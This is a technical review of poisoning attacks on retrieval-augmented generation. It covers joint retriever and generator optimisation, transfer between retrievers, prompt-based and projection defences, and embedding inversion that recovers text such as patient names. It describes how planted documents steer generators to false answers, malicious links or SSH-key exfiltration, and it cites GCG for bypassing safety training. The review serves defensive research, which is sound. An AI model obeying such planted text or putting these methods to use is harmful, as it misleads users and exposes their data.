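A planted document that ranks first can still fail, because the generator may not repeat its claim. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's Open WebUI test, crafted passages reached the generator almost twice as often as they changed its answer.

Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, found a much wider gap. As a baseline for their own attack, they ran an earlier one, PoisonedRAG, using Contriever's gradients, with GPT-4o as the generator. Every crafted passage scored higher than its genuine counterpart, yet GPT-4o answered 83 of 100 Natural Questions items correctly, compared with 82 when the corpus was clean.

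An attacker who also has the generator's weights can compute how likely the generator is to give the false answer after reading a document, then edit the document until that answer becomes likely.

### Two objectives for one text

The retrieval objective is the similarity score from the previous section. The generation objective is the probability of a target answer *T*, such as a false support address. A generator writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

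*P*(*T* | *q*, *R*) = Π *P*(*t*ᵢ | *q*, *R*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *q* is the question, *R* the retrieved documents, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on the tokens of *T*. Attackers usually minimise the loss *L*gen = −log *P*(*T* | *q*, *R*), which is 0 when the generator is certain to give the answer *T* and 4.6 when the probability is 1%. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a 2023 method designed to bypass the safety training of language models, lowers this loss in much the same way that HotFlip raises a similarity score.

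Getting the document retrieved and steering the generator can conflict because both depend on the same tokens. A string that steers the generator usually has little to do with the question's subject, so it can move the document's embedding away from the question's. Words that move the embedding back may not support the false claim, or may garble it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Joint-GCG* (2026), measured the effect of optimising for the generator alone. On Natural Questions with Contriever, only 72% of the documents were retrieved. One generator gave the attacker's answer to 72% of questions and the other to 70%. Nearly every retrieved document therefore produced the attacker's answer, and almost all the failed attacks failed because the document was not retrieved.

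### From two stages to one

PoisonedRAG (2024) handled the two objectives with separate pieces of text. According to *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a passage that asserts the false answer, and the attacker puts the question in front of it to help the passage rank. In the white-box version, the attacker also uses HotFlip on the retriever. Neither version uses the generator's weights.

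*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients from the retriever and then from the generator. The attacker plants a single document that should be retrieved whenever a question mentions a chosen name, such as a brand. The first stage optimises a string to be similar to questions that contain the name and dissimilar to the same questions without it. (A passage that simply repeated the name never reached the top *k*.) The second stage adds another string, optimised so that the generator begins its response with chosen words. This order is a weakness because the attacker optimises the first string for a document that doesn't yet contain the second, and adding the second changes the document's embedding.

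Joint-GCG instead optimises one string of 32 tokens against both models at every step. Its loss is a weighted sum:

*L* = (1 − α) · *L*gen + α · *L*ret

*L*ret is the negative cosine similarity between the question and the document, and *L*gen counts only while the document is in the top *k*. To choose token swaps, the attacker needs the gradients of both losses in a common form, which the two models don't provide.

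The first mismatch is that the retriever and the generator have different token vocabularies. Each gradient is a table with a row for every position in the string and a column for every token that could go there, so the two tables have different columns. Wang and colleagues train a small network that maps the generator's token vectors into the retriever's vector space. They then express each retriever token as a weighted mixture of generator tokens and use those weights to convert the retriever's columns into the generator's.

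The rows don't match either, because the models split text in different places. Suppose the retriever splits "support" into "sup" and "port", with gradient values of 0.8 and 0.4 for some candidate replacement, while the generator splits it into "supp" and "ort". Joint-GCG assigns the retriever's values to individual characters, then averages them over the generator's tokens. If each character gets its token's value, "supp" gets (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4)/4 = 0.7 and "ort" gets 0.4.

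The remaining question is how much weight each model should have. Joint-GCG sets α from the document's current lead over the best genuine document, measured in units of the average gap between neighbouring results:

α = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−lead))

Suppose the best genuine document scores 0.80 and neighbouring results differ by 0.02 on average. A planted document at 0.84 has a lead of 2, so α is 0.12 and the search focuses on the generator. If the document falls to 0.76, the lead is −2, α rises to 0.88, and the search returns to improving retrieval. A clear lead helps even when the document is already in the top *k*, since Wang and colleagues observed that higher-ranked documents influence the answer more.

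The combined gradient only produces a shortlist. The attacker runs each candidate through both models and keeps the one with the lowest joint loss.

### What joint optimisation gained

Wang and colleagues tested two retrievers (Contriever and BGE) and two generators (Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B) on MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which makes 12 combinations. The attacker planted one document per target question. The main baselines were GCG, applied to the generator alone, and LIAR, which gives 16 tokens to each model and optimises for the retriever first.

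| Method | Average answer success rate | Range over 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| False claim without optimisation | 44% | 27–60% |
| GCG, generator only | 86% | 67–99% |
| LIAR, retriever then generator | 91% | 84–98% |
| Joint-GCG | 95% | 87–99% |

Access to both the retriever's and the generator's weights more than doubled the attacker's success, but most of that gain was possible before Joint-GCG. Wang and colleagues highlight an improvement of up to 25 percentage points, but that is over GCG in a case where GCG performed poorly on retrieval. The largest improvement over LIAR is nine points, and the average is about four.

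The elaborate conversion between vocabularies also matters less than one might expect from the design. When Wang and colleagues removed both alignment steps in tests with Contriever, answer success fell by between 0 and 2.3 points. Removing the retriever's part of the loss lowered it by up to six points. Much of the benefit probably comes from checking every candidate against both models, which anyone who has downloaded them can do without alignment.

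These results also depend on the attacker knowing which other documents the system retrieves for the question, which public weights do not reveal. The attacker needs those documents to compute *L*gen and the lead. Wang and colleagues argue that this access is realistic because many RAG systems cite their sources. They also tested an attacker who lacks it and uses documents written by GPT-4o mini instead. On MS MARCO with Contriever and Llama3, answer success fell from 94% to 62%, compared with 51% for the unoptimised text. With BGE and Llama3, it fell from 87% to 41%, compared with 31% for the unoptimised text. Without the competing documents, optimisation therefore added only about ten points, even though the attacker had perfect copies of both models.

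The optimised text also lost most of its effect on other generators. On MS MARCO with BGE, documents optimised on Llama3 succeeded 41% of the time on Qwen2, and documents optimised on Qwen2 succeeded 41% of the time on Llama3. Unoptimised text succeeded 27% and 31% of the time on those two models, and text optimised for the model under attack reached 92% and 87%, so about a fifth of the gain from optimisation carried over to the other generator. On GPT-4o, the gain over unoptimised text was 2%. An operator whose generator is closed, or differs from the one used for optimisation, therefore faces something much closer to the unoptimised attack. Wang and colleagues describe the transfer as unprecedented, which may be true relative to earlier attacks.

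In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticise Joint-GCG and several other attacks for assuming that the system stores the planted text whole and that the user types the expected question. In a real system, chunking can split an optimised string, and in their experiments even slight rewording of a question could halve an attack's effectiveness. Their method trains a language model to write poisoned text, rewarding it for text that still works when the question is reworded or the system processes the document in unknown ways. It uses surrogate models throughout and assumes no knowledge of the target system.

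### TPARAG and Eyes-on-Me

Two other attacks use an open generator in different ways, and need different things from it.

TPARAG, an attack by Li, Zhang and Zhang, needs no gradients. A small open model rewrites genuine passages, and the attacker records the other likely tokens at each position. The attacker then tries those tokens in places that hold the same type of information as the answer, such as a date or a person's name. Of the versions similar enough to the question, the attacker keeps the one that makes the correct answer least probable. The attack needs token probabilities only from the attacker's own model. The deployed generator was GPT-4o, whose weights are not public.

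TPARAG's effect is less specific because it makes the right answer less likely without making any particular wrong answer more likely. It might stop a customer from getting the true support address but wouldn't reliably supply the attacker's. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% to between 45% and 68% on Natural Questions, depending on which small model the attacker used. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, it fell from 92% to between 7% and 48%.

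The experiment is also one of the few to measure how much the retriever's weights add to an attack that already works. When the attacker could score candidates with the real retriever instead of a public substitute, retrieval success rose to nearly 100% for most of the small models. But GPT-4o's average accuracy across the four small models fell only slightly on Natural Questions (58.3% to 58.0%) and TriviaQA (65.0% to 63.3%), and modestly on PopQA (28.8% to 24.0%). With 100 questions per dataset, differences of this size are hard to distinguish from noise.

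*Eyes-on-Me* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, needs access to the generator's internal workings. As a generator processes text, many parallel units called attention heads calculate how much weight each token should give to the tokens before it. *Eyes-on-Me* found heads whose attention to a planted instruction correlated strongly with the attack's success. It then optimised the tokens around the instruction to draw more attention from those heads, and did the same separately for the retriever. Because this objective doesn't refer to a particular answer, the attacker can compute the surrounding tokens once and swap in new instructions later. The optimisation took five minutes in total, while Phantom took about five minutes for each new target phrase.

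Across 18 combinations of dataset, retriever and generator, the full attack succeeded 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for Phantom and 26.4% for text that a language model wrote without optimisation. The comparison with unoptimised text is shaky because the reported figures for that text are identical for all three datasets and both retrievers. The generators had only 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, and the corpus held 1,000 documents.

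Success depended heavily on the attacker's goal. In one configuration, the attack made the generator open with a fixed sentence 37% of the time, ask for the user's age 19% of the time, and insert a malicious link 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues also report success rates of 96% or more when they tried the part of the document optimised for the generator on other models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested that part alone, so the results don't show that a complete document would be retrieved and obeyed at a similar rate.

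### What ordinary instructions do to the results

The operator's instructions to the generator can change these results as much as the choice of attack does. Dai and colleagues collected instructions common in research papers and public prompt libraries and added them to a basic RAG prompt. They tested five earlier attacks on Natural Questions, with Contriever as the retriever and five generators: GPT-4o mini, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek V3, and the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. The table gives the answer success rate averaged over the five attacks.

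| Added instruction | All five generators | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer short | 73.6% | 81.6% | 71.6% |
| None | 56.0% | 73.8% | 44.8% |
| Use real-world knowledge | 35.1% | 61.0% | 29.4% |
| Check the context for false information | 32.5% | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| Check the context and use real-world knowledge | 22.9% | 38.8% | 20.2% |

Dai and colleagues summarise the effect as a drop from 82.3% to 22.3%, but their detailed results don't quite support this. The 82.3% matches the average for the three strongest attacks, which fell to 26.1%, while the average for all five fell from 73.6% to 22.9%. The starting figures also come from the prompt that asks for short answers, which helps the attacker. Compared with a prompt that has no added instruction, the two checking instructions still cut average success by more than half, from 56.0% to 22.9%, with only two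 sentences of plain English.

The three strongest attacks, GASLITE and the two versions of PoisonedRAG, already got their text retrieved 96% to 100% of the time, so better retrieval would not have made the attacks succeed. In a later experiment on Natural Questions with a stronger defensive prompt, white-box PoisonedRAG and GASLITE filled all five retrieved places with malicious text, but GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's answer only 48% and 46% of the time, respectively. It often did not repeat the false claim even though no genuine document had been retrieved to contradict it.

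Access to the retriever's weights made almost no difference to the final answer in this study. With the short-answer prompt, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG averaged 83% and the two attacks that used retriever gradients averaged 82%. With both checking instructions, the black-box version averaged 27%, white-box PoisonedRAG 23% and GASLITE 28%. The test favoured the black-box attacker, who knew the exact question and faced Contriever, the retriever on which pasting in the question works best.

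### How far the results carry to other generators

The success rates above 90% for joint optimisation come from generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and those for Eyes-on-Me from even smaller ones. An operator who runs the same model with a similar prompt can use these rates to estimate what a well-informed attacker could achieve. They are a poor guide for systems whose generator is larger or is instructed to question its sources.

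However, Dai and colleagues' study doesn't prove that such instructions would stop Joint-GCG. None of the five attacks they tested uses the generator's weights. An attacker who guessed the operator's instructions could include them in the prompt while optimising, and the search would then look for text that works in spite of them. Nobody has reported that experiment in any of these papers. The poor transfer between Llama3 and Qwen2 suggests that optimised text is fragile, but changing a prompt is a smaller disturbance than changing the model. (Dai and colleagues did overcome the checking instructions, but by altering the retriever as well as the corpus.)

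The instructions also only help a generator correct what it already knows. All the questions in the study are about public facts, many of which the models had probably learned in training. But if a generator has never seen a company's true support address, it has nothing to compare a false one with, even when instructed to use real-world knowledge. The TPARAG results loosely support this, since GPT-4o's accuracy fell furthest on PopQA, where retrieved documents had helped it most. Dai and colleagues also don't report how often the checking instructions made a generator reject true documents newer than its training data, which operators would want to know before adopting the instructions.

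Tests on newer generators are scarce. The newest generator in Dai and colleagues' study is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Under the stronger defensive prompt, white-box PoisonedRAG and GASLITE succeeded against it 21% and 22% of the time on Natural Questions, less than half their rates against GPT-4o mini. The four attacks that optimise against an open generator (Phantom, Joint-GCG, TPARAG and Eyes-on-Me) used only generators from 2024 or earlier for that optimisation.

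How much better newer generators resist false documents seems to depend on the attack. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five black-box attacks on eight generators from four vendors and found that none was strongest on every generator. Its own attack, which mentions the correct answer in order to dismiss it, did best on Mistral-7B, while others did better on some of the other generators. *InceptionRAG* splits a false claim between two documents that look harmless separately, so the generator has to combine them to reach the attacker's answer. Better reasoning is no obvious protection against this attack, because it relies on the generator to draw that inference. A low success rate for PoisonedRAG on a new model is therefore weak evidence that the model would resist a different kind of document.

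## When the attacker's copy differs from the deployed retriever

With an exact copy of the retriever, an attacker can compute its scores and gradients. The attacker loses both if the operator deploys a different model. If the operator uses a closed model behind a public API, the attacker loses only the gradients, since anyone with an account can embed a text and see the exact vector.

An attacker who lacks the deployed model can craft documents on a surrogate and hope they transfer, meaning they also succeed on the deployed model. Transfer depends mostly on how closely the two models are related and what kind of text the documents contain.

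### The same checkpoint and its relatives

An attack built with the exact checkpoint can still work when users' questions differ considerably from those the attacker used. Ben-Tov and Sharif rescored their GASLITE passages on only the 30% of test questions least similar to any question the attacker had used. Success fell from 72% to 59% for questions about mortgages and from 64% to 57% for questions about the iPhone. Passages computed from a broad sample of web searches also worked on other sets of questions, especially those confined to one field, such as finance or scientific claims.

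A change of model does much more damage. When Ben-Tov and Sharif tried the passages crafted for each retriever on all the others, they found that transfer was generally limited and occurred mainly within three families:

- Contriever and its further-trained version, Contriever-MS.
- E5 and Arctic, which its developers trained on top of E5.
- All-MPNet and Multi-QA MPNet, which started from the same pretrained language model but had different retrieval training. One scores by cosine similarity and the other by dot product.

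Even within these families, transfer was weaker when the attacker targeted every possible question instead of a single subject.

Companies often download a public retriever and fine-tune it. Of these models, Contriever-MS and Arctic come closest to that situation, since each began as another published retriever. Passages still transferred to some extent despite the substantial further training. The GASLITE search did not optimise for transfer, so an attacker who optimised against several related models at once might do better.

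### Almost no transfer among eight retrievers

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer between retrievers in their April 2026 study. They inserted the 50 documents that HotFlip had produced for each of the eight retrievers, unchanged, into the corpora of the other seven. Across all three datasets and five random seeds, every top-20 appearance rate was below 1%.

These documents transferred poorly partly because most of them barely worked on the model they were made for. In 19 of the 24 combinations of retriever and dataset, the retriever returned them for fewer than a quarter of the questions, even when the attacker had its exact weights. GTE returned none of the documents made for it.

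The documents made for Contriever were retrieved for 89% to 99.5% of questions on Contriever and under 1% on every other retriever. However, Contriever was the only one of the eight retrievers that scored by dot product, so any advantage the search had gained by inflating norms did not carry over to the other seven.

Linq and BGE-M3 provide cleaner evidence because both use cosine similarity. On HotpotQA, documents made for these models were retrieved for 44% and 55% of questions, respectively, when the deployed retriever had exactly the same weights, but still for under 1% of questions on any other retriever.

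Sharing a base model didn't help the attack transfer either. ReasonEmbed and the Qwen3 retriever are both built from Qwen3 language models with 8 billion parameters. Documents made for ReasonEmbed were retrieved for 24% of HotpotQA questions on ReasonEmbed and under 1% on the Qwen3 retriever. Attacks did transfer between the two MPNet models, and the difference may come from the breadth of the target. Li and colleagues targeted every question in a dataset, and GASLITE's transfer also weakened when its target was that broad.

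The study did not test a stronger kind of black-box attack, in which the attacker first trains a surrogate to imitate the target's behaviour and then optimises against the surrogate. Li and colleagues left it out because a poor imitation would make the target look safer than it is, and because training good imitations of several models with billions of parameters would be expensive. They warn that such an attack could in principle come much closer to white-box results than direct transfer does. The rates below 1% therefore apply to an attacker who only reuses documents made for another public model.

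### Documents that are relevant to begin with

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reported far more transfer with a different kind of document. For each target question, the attacker starts with the passage the retriever already ranks first. A gradient-guided search edits this passage three tokens at a time to keep it close to the question, and rejects edits that make it read unnaturally. A language model then adds a sentence asserting the false answer in the passage's style, so the finished document looks like an ordinary text on the right subject.

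Qian used Contriever to make one document for each of 3,452 Natural Questions items and planted them in a corpus of 361,000 passages. Qian then tested the same documents on five retrievers not used to make them. One of these, ColBERTv2, compares questions and documents token by token instead of giving each a single vector.

| Retriever | Top-10 appearance rate | Answer success rate |
|---|---|---|
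| Contriever (the attacker's copy) | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 (closed) | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 (closed) | 57.2% | 34.6% |

The five unfamiliar retrievers average 64.7%, a striking contrast with the rates below 1%. But the two studies differ in more than the natural wording of the documents. Each of Qian's documents targeted one known question, while those of Li and colleagues had to be retrieved for questions the attacker had never seen. Qian's corpus was also much smaller than the full Natural Questions corpus of 2.7 million passages, so each document competed with fewer passages.

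It's also unclear how much the gradients contributed to the transfer. They clearly helped on Contriever, where the full method got the document into the top ten for 84.6% of questions, compared with 38.2% when Qian skipped the gradient-guided edits and only added the false sentence to the original passage. But Qian didn't test documents without these edits on the other five retrievers. If those documents would have reached the top ten 38% of the time there too, the edits added about 26 points, but if the rate would have been 65%, the edits added nothing and the whole result came from choosing a relevant passage to start with.

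In another experiment, Qian started from passages drawn at random from the corpus, most of which were presumably unrelated to the question. The rate on Contriever fell by 22 points, to about 63%. Gradients can therefore make up for a poor starting point on the model used to compute them, but Qian reports no test of whether these documents transfer to other retrievers.

Some of the study's comparisons also seem to understate earlier attacks. In Qian's reimplementation, GASLITE reached the top ten for 72% of MS MARCO questions on Contriever, whereas in the original experiments it ranked first for all 50 known questions on the same model and dataset. Qian's version seems to have put more weight on fluent text, which may explain some of the gap. The gap doesn't directly affect the transfer rates, but it is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the exact figures.

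The attack also requires some knowledge of the corpus. The attacker has to see which passage the system ranks first, or find a similar one. This is easy when the corpus is Wikipedia and hard when it is a company's private archive.

### Why relevance carries over and optimised strings don't

Developers train retrievers to place a question near the passages that answer it. Two good retrievers will therefore give broadly similar rankings to a passage that discusses the question, even if their designs and training data differ. But training doesn't make them rank a meaningless string of word fragments similarly, because such strings rarely appear in the training data.

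A simplified model shows how this affects transfer. Suppose the score that retriever A gives a document is the sum of two parts:

*s*_A(*q*, *d*) = *r*(*q*, *d*) + *e*_A(*q*, *d*)

Here *r* is the document's real relevance, which every competent retriever captures, and *e*_A is A's own error. A search for the highest score raises whichever part is easier to raise, which for a string of fragments is almost entirely the error. If the errors of retrievers A and B have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, a document with an error of *e*_A on A will have an error of about ρ · *e*_A on B.

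Suppose a document needs a score of 0.80 to reach the top ten on any model, and the attacker has two documents that both score 0.90 on A:

| Document | Relevance | Error on A | Score on A | Score on a close relative (ρ = 0.9) | Score on an unrelated model (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of fragments | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Edited relevant passage | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

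The string succeeds on a close relative but fails once ρ drops below 0.83. On a completely unrelated retriever, the relevant passage falls only 0.02 short of the score it needs, so it will reach the top ten for some questions and narrowly miss it for others. None of these studies measured ρ, and real scores don't divide so neatly, but the calculation reproduces the main pattern in the results, which is that strings transfer within families and almost never between them, while relevant passages transfer fairly widely.

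A different tokeniser makes the attack string even less effective. The deployed retriever may split the same characters into different tokens from the ones the attacker chose, so the network receives a different input.

The model may also explain why narrow attacks transfer better than broad ones. A passage made for one known question usually outscores the genuine passages by a wide margin. In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's examples for E5, the crafted passage had a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the question, compared with 0.905 for the best genuine passage. Such a passage can lose some of its advantage on another retriever and still rank first. A passage made for thousands of questions only just reaches the top ten for many of them, so a small drop in similarity is enough to push it out.

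### Closed models with a public API

A public API for a closed model gives the attacker the exact vector for any text, which is a great help in crafting a document. A closed model is therefore not necessarily the hardest target, even though the attacker can't download it.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, built an attack that requires the attacker only to know the user's question and plant a single document, with no access to the rest of the corpus. The document consists of a short optimised prefix followed by any text the attacker chooses.

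To find the prefix, the attacker uses the cross-entropy method, a technique that statisticians developed for simulating rare events. The search begins with every token equally likely at every position. It draws a batch of random prefixes, scores them through the API, and keeps the best few. It then makes the tokens in those prefixes more likely at the positions where they occurred, and draws a new batch. The update for a token *v* at position *i* is a weighted average:

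new *p*ᵢ(*v*) = (1 − α) · old *p*ᵢ(*v*) + α · (share of the best prefixes with *v* at position *i*)

If a token starts with a probability of 1 in 30,000 and appears in 20% of the best prefixes, an α of 0.5 raises its probability to about 10% after one round. The search therefore concentrates on promising tokens quickly, without using a gradient.

Testing every token in the vocabulary at each position would take 300,000 API calls for a ten-token prefix and a vocabulary of 30,000. Chang and colleagues prove that the number of calls their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The proof assumes that each token contributes separately to the score, which isn't true of real retrievers, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

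Those experiments covered 11 retrieval benchmarks and eight open and closed embedding models. The attack got its malicious text retrieved nearly 100% of the time, for as little as $0.21 per target question on OpenAI's models. Malicious text without an optimised prefix was never retrieved. In one full demonstration, a user asked an assistant to summarise emails on a common topic. A single planted email caused GPT-4o to send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in over 80% of trials.

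The attacker in that study knows the question, but Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, tested an attacker who knows only the subject. TROPT is a software toolkit that lets researchers apply any of 17 text-search methods to different kinds of model. The attacker used 61 questions about Harry Potter to write ten passages, planted them among the 8 million passages of MS MARCO, and was judged on 62 other questions about Harry Potter. The attacker used GASLITE with gradients against the open retriever E5, and random search against OpenAI's closed text-embedding-3-small. Random search changes a few tokens at random and keeps any change that improves the score.

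The passages reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the unseen questions on both models, a difference of two or three questions. This is a small demonstration with one subject and one closed model. It also can't show how much gradients help, because the model and the search method changed together. For example, OpenAI's model might have been easier to attack than E5.

In a more controlled comparison, also in TROPT, Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 search methods equal computation and ranked them by how well they minimised a target loss. They tested the methods on prompts that bypass language models' safety training, then on passages that attack four open retrievers. In the retriever test, the three best methods all used gradients. In the safety test, the best method had an average rank of about 3, and a version of it with the gradient replaced by random numbers had an average rank of about 5. This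 gradient-free version roughly matched GCG, the standard gradient method, and easily beat the most basic gradient method, which uses the gradient's estimate without checking it. The rankings in the two tests were very similar overall. Gradients therefore help, but search design can matter just as much.

An attacker who works through an API leaves traces, since the provider can see thousands of strange texts arriving from one account. But the provider is usually not the company under attack, and that company's own logs would contain no sign of this activity.

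### When gradients add much and when they add little

An attacker who knows the exact question may not even need an API. When Dai and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on Contriever, the white-box version got its text retrieved 100% of the time, and the black-box version, which only pastes in the question, succeeded 96% of the time.

That result doesn't carry over to every retriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif made the same comparison on three newer models, with 50 known questions each:

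| Retriever | Pasted question: first place | Pasted question: top ten | GASLITE: first place | GASLITE: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) | 98% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Stella (1.5 billion parameters) | 38% | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 16% | 47% | 100% | 100% |

Using gradients gave the attacker no improvement over the simplest available method on Qwen3, but on GTE-ModernBERT it doubled the chance of reaching the top ten results and guaranteed first place.

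Gradients help much more when the attacker doesn't know the question. The next table compares the methods. Their results come from different models and test sets, so only large differences are meaningful.

| What the attacker knows | Pasting in questions | Search through an API | Gradients (GASLITE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact question (one document) | 31–100% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| The subject (ten documents) | About 1% on average | 72–76% for one subject | About 61% on average |
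| Almost nothing (100 documents) | 0–8% | Not tested | 0.5–94% |

Pasting questions into a text fails to cover a whole subject because each pasted question gets the text retrieved only for questions that closely resemble it. Searching for one text that suits many questions avoids this problem, but it requires accurate scores for many candidates, which the attacker can get from either the weights or an API.

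Public weights therefore help an attacker most when the attacker knows the subject but not the question, and has no API that returns vectors from the same model. Most open retrievers have no such API by default, because users normally download the model. The weights help little when the question is predictable. For example, a customer looking for a company's support address will probably phrase the question in one of a few dozen ways, and an attacker who can plant a few dozen documents could cover many of them without computing gradients.

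### Keeping the model's name secret

An operator who can't withdraw a public model could try to keep the attacker from knowing or possessing the deployed version. The easiest way is to not disclose which retriever the system uses.

The identification tests by Garra and colleagues have already shown that keeping the retriever secret is a weak defense for systems that search by embeddings alone. Even without identifying the model, an attacker could craft one passage for each of the five or ten most popular retrievers and plant them all. Computing the extra passages would take only a few hours, so the main drawback would be the greater risk that someone notices them. Secrecy also doesn't protect against documents that rank highly because they are relevant, since these work on many retrievers.

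### Secret projections

The operator could also apply a secret transformation to every vector, so that the stored vectors no longer match those the public model produces. A rotation is the most natural choice because it doesn't reduce search quality, but for the same reason it doesn't stop poisoning.

Let *u* be the vector of a question, *v* the vector of a document, and *W* the matrix of the secret rotation. *W* is orthogonal, which means that *W*ᵀ*W* is the identity matrix. The dot product after the rotation is

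(*Wu*) · (*Wv*) = *u*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*Wv* = *u*ᵀ*v* = *u* · *v*

Applying the same rotation *W* to question and document embeddings leaves every score and ranking unchanged. For example, a quarter turn sends the question (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the document (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and their dot product remains 3. Cosine similarity also stays the same because a rotation preserves lengths. The attacker doesn't need to know *W*, since the attacker supplies text and the operator's software embeds and rotates it. Using different rotations for questions and documents would change the scores, but it would also ruin the search for genuine documents.

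A secret matrix that also stretches or squeezes the vectors changes the rankings, but it may not help much against a passage made for a known question. If a document vector points in the same direction as the question vector, it will still do so after any linear transformation that doesn't collapse them to zero. The passages that Ben-Tov and Sharif crafted for known questions come close to this, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the question on both E5 and MiniLM. Genuine passages usually lie further from the question, so a distortion strong enough to push the crafted passage out of the results would probably disrupt the rankings of many genuine ones. None of these studies tested such a defence.

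### Private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the retriever on the company's own data is more promising because it changes how the model processes text, so the attacker's copy no longer gives the deployed model's exact scores or gradients.

None of these transfer studies tested a privately fine-tuned retriever, so the evidence is indirect, and it is also mixed. The transfer from Contriever to Contriever-MS and from E5 to Arctic suggests that crafted passages can still work after a large amount of additional training. A company that fine-tunes on a few thousand of its own questions, or trains only a small adapter, would probably change the model much less, so more of the attack should carry over. But documents failed to transfer from ReasonEmbed to Qwen3, which suggests that separate retrieval training can defeat a broad attack even when two models share a base.

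A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could fine-tune one public retriever to several different degrees, craft passages on the original, and measure how quickly the passages' success rate declines as fine-tuning increases. They would also need to include relevant passages without optimised text and passages with the question pasted in, since private fine-tuning offers no obvious protection against either. Fine-tuning might make a relevant planted document rank higher if the model becomes better at recognising the company's subjects, but genuine documents would benefit too, so the net effect is hard to predict.

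If the system shows its search results, an attacker could also collect them and train a surrogate to imitate the fine-tuned private model, starting from the public version. Li and colleagues left this attack untested. It should be easier when the attacker already has the public version, because the surrogate only has to learn what fine-tuning changed.

Private fine-tuning also protects a model only while the model stays private. If the company lets customers or partners embed their own text with it, they can see its exact vectors, which are all that the method of Chang and colleagues requires.

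## Recovering text from leaked embeddings

A copy of the retriever helps an attacker put text into a RAG system. If the attacker has also stolen the system's stored vectors, the copy can help recover text from them, which researchers call embedding inversion.

An attacker who steals the whole database may not need to invert the embeddings, because the generator reads the chunks as text and the operator must store that text somewhere, often right next to the vectors. Inversion matters when the vectors leak without the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted databases that receive only vectors and return the index of the best match, which the customer looks up in their own files. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) covers another case, reconstructing text from vectors that users had deleted but that the database's search index still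 held.

### Testing guesses and training an inverter

An attacker with the right encoder can embed any guessed text and compare the result with a stolen vector. If the cosine similarity is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly right, because different texts very rarely share a vector.

Guessing possible texts and comparing their embeddings with the leaked ones works best on formulaic documents. Suppose a clinic stores thousands of form letters in which only the patient's name and diagnosis vary. With 10,000 possible names and 500 diagnoses, there are five million possible letters, and the attacker can embed them all and pick the closest match to each leaked vector. Open weights let the attacker do this without API fees, but they aren't essential. Morris and colleagues calculate that embedding five million 70-token texts through OpenAI's API cost $35 at 2023 prices.

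When a text has too many possible versions to list, as an ordinary email does, the attacker can train an inverter, a language model that takes a vector as input and writes the text that produced it. Training requires millions of texts paired with their vectors, and anyone who can run the encoder can make these pairs from public text.

### Vec2Text

The inverter that Morris and colleagues trained on five million Wikipedia passages usually recovered the gist on its first attempt but almost never the exact words. Their method, Vec2Text, therefore adds a second model that corrects the guess. In each round, the attacker embeds the current guess and gives the corrector the target vector *e*, the guess's vector *ê*, the difference *e* − *ê*, and the guess's text. The corrector then writes a new guess, and this repeats up to 50 times. The most thorough version keeps several guesses and continues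 with those whose vectors are closest to the target.

In one example, the first guess at a passage about a German glass artist had the right name and country but the wrong birth date and town. The fourth guess matched the original exactly, including the punctuation.

| Encoder | Text length | Exact recovery | Word overlap (token F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open) | 32 tokens | 92% | 99 |
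| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 (closed) | 32 tokens | 61% | 96 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 (closed) | About 81 tokens | 8% | 84 |

The corrector depends on re-embedding its guesses. A simpler version that kept only one guess recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 4% for a corrector that was not given the guess's vector. The attacker therefore needs the encoder during the attack as well as for training.

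*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the best result, 94% exact recovery from GTR-base, and found that Vec2Text is sensitive to length. An inverter that Morris's team had trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 5% of 32-token texts. It also recovered 36% of weak passwords and 4% of strong ones, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture.

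### Exact words, names and topics

An attacker rarely needs to recover the full text exactly. When Morris and colleagues inverted embeddings of 32-token extracts from clinical notes, they recovered 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the patients' full names. Other researchers had inserted these invented names into anonymised records. By contrast, one reconstruction kept nearly all of a note's medical content but changed the surname "Arntson" to "Arpson".

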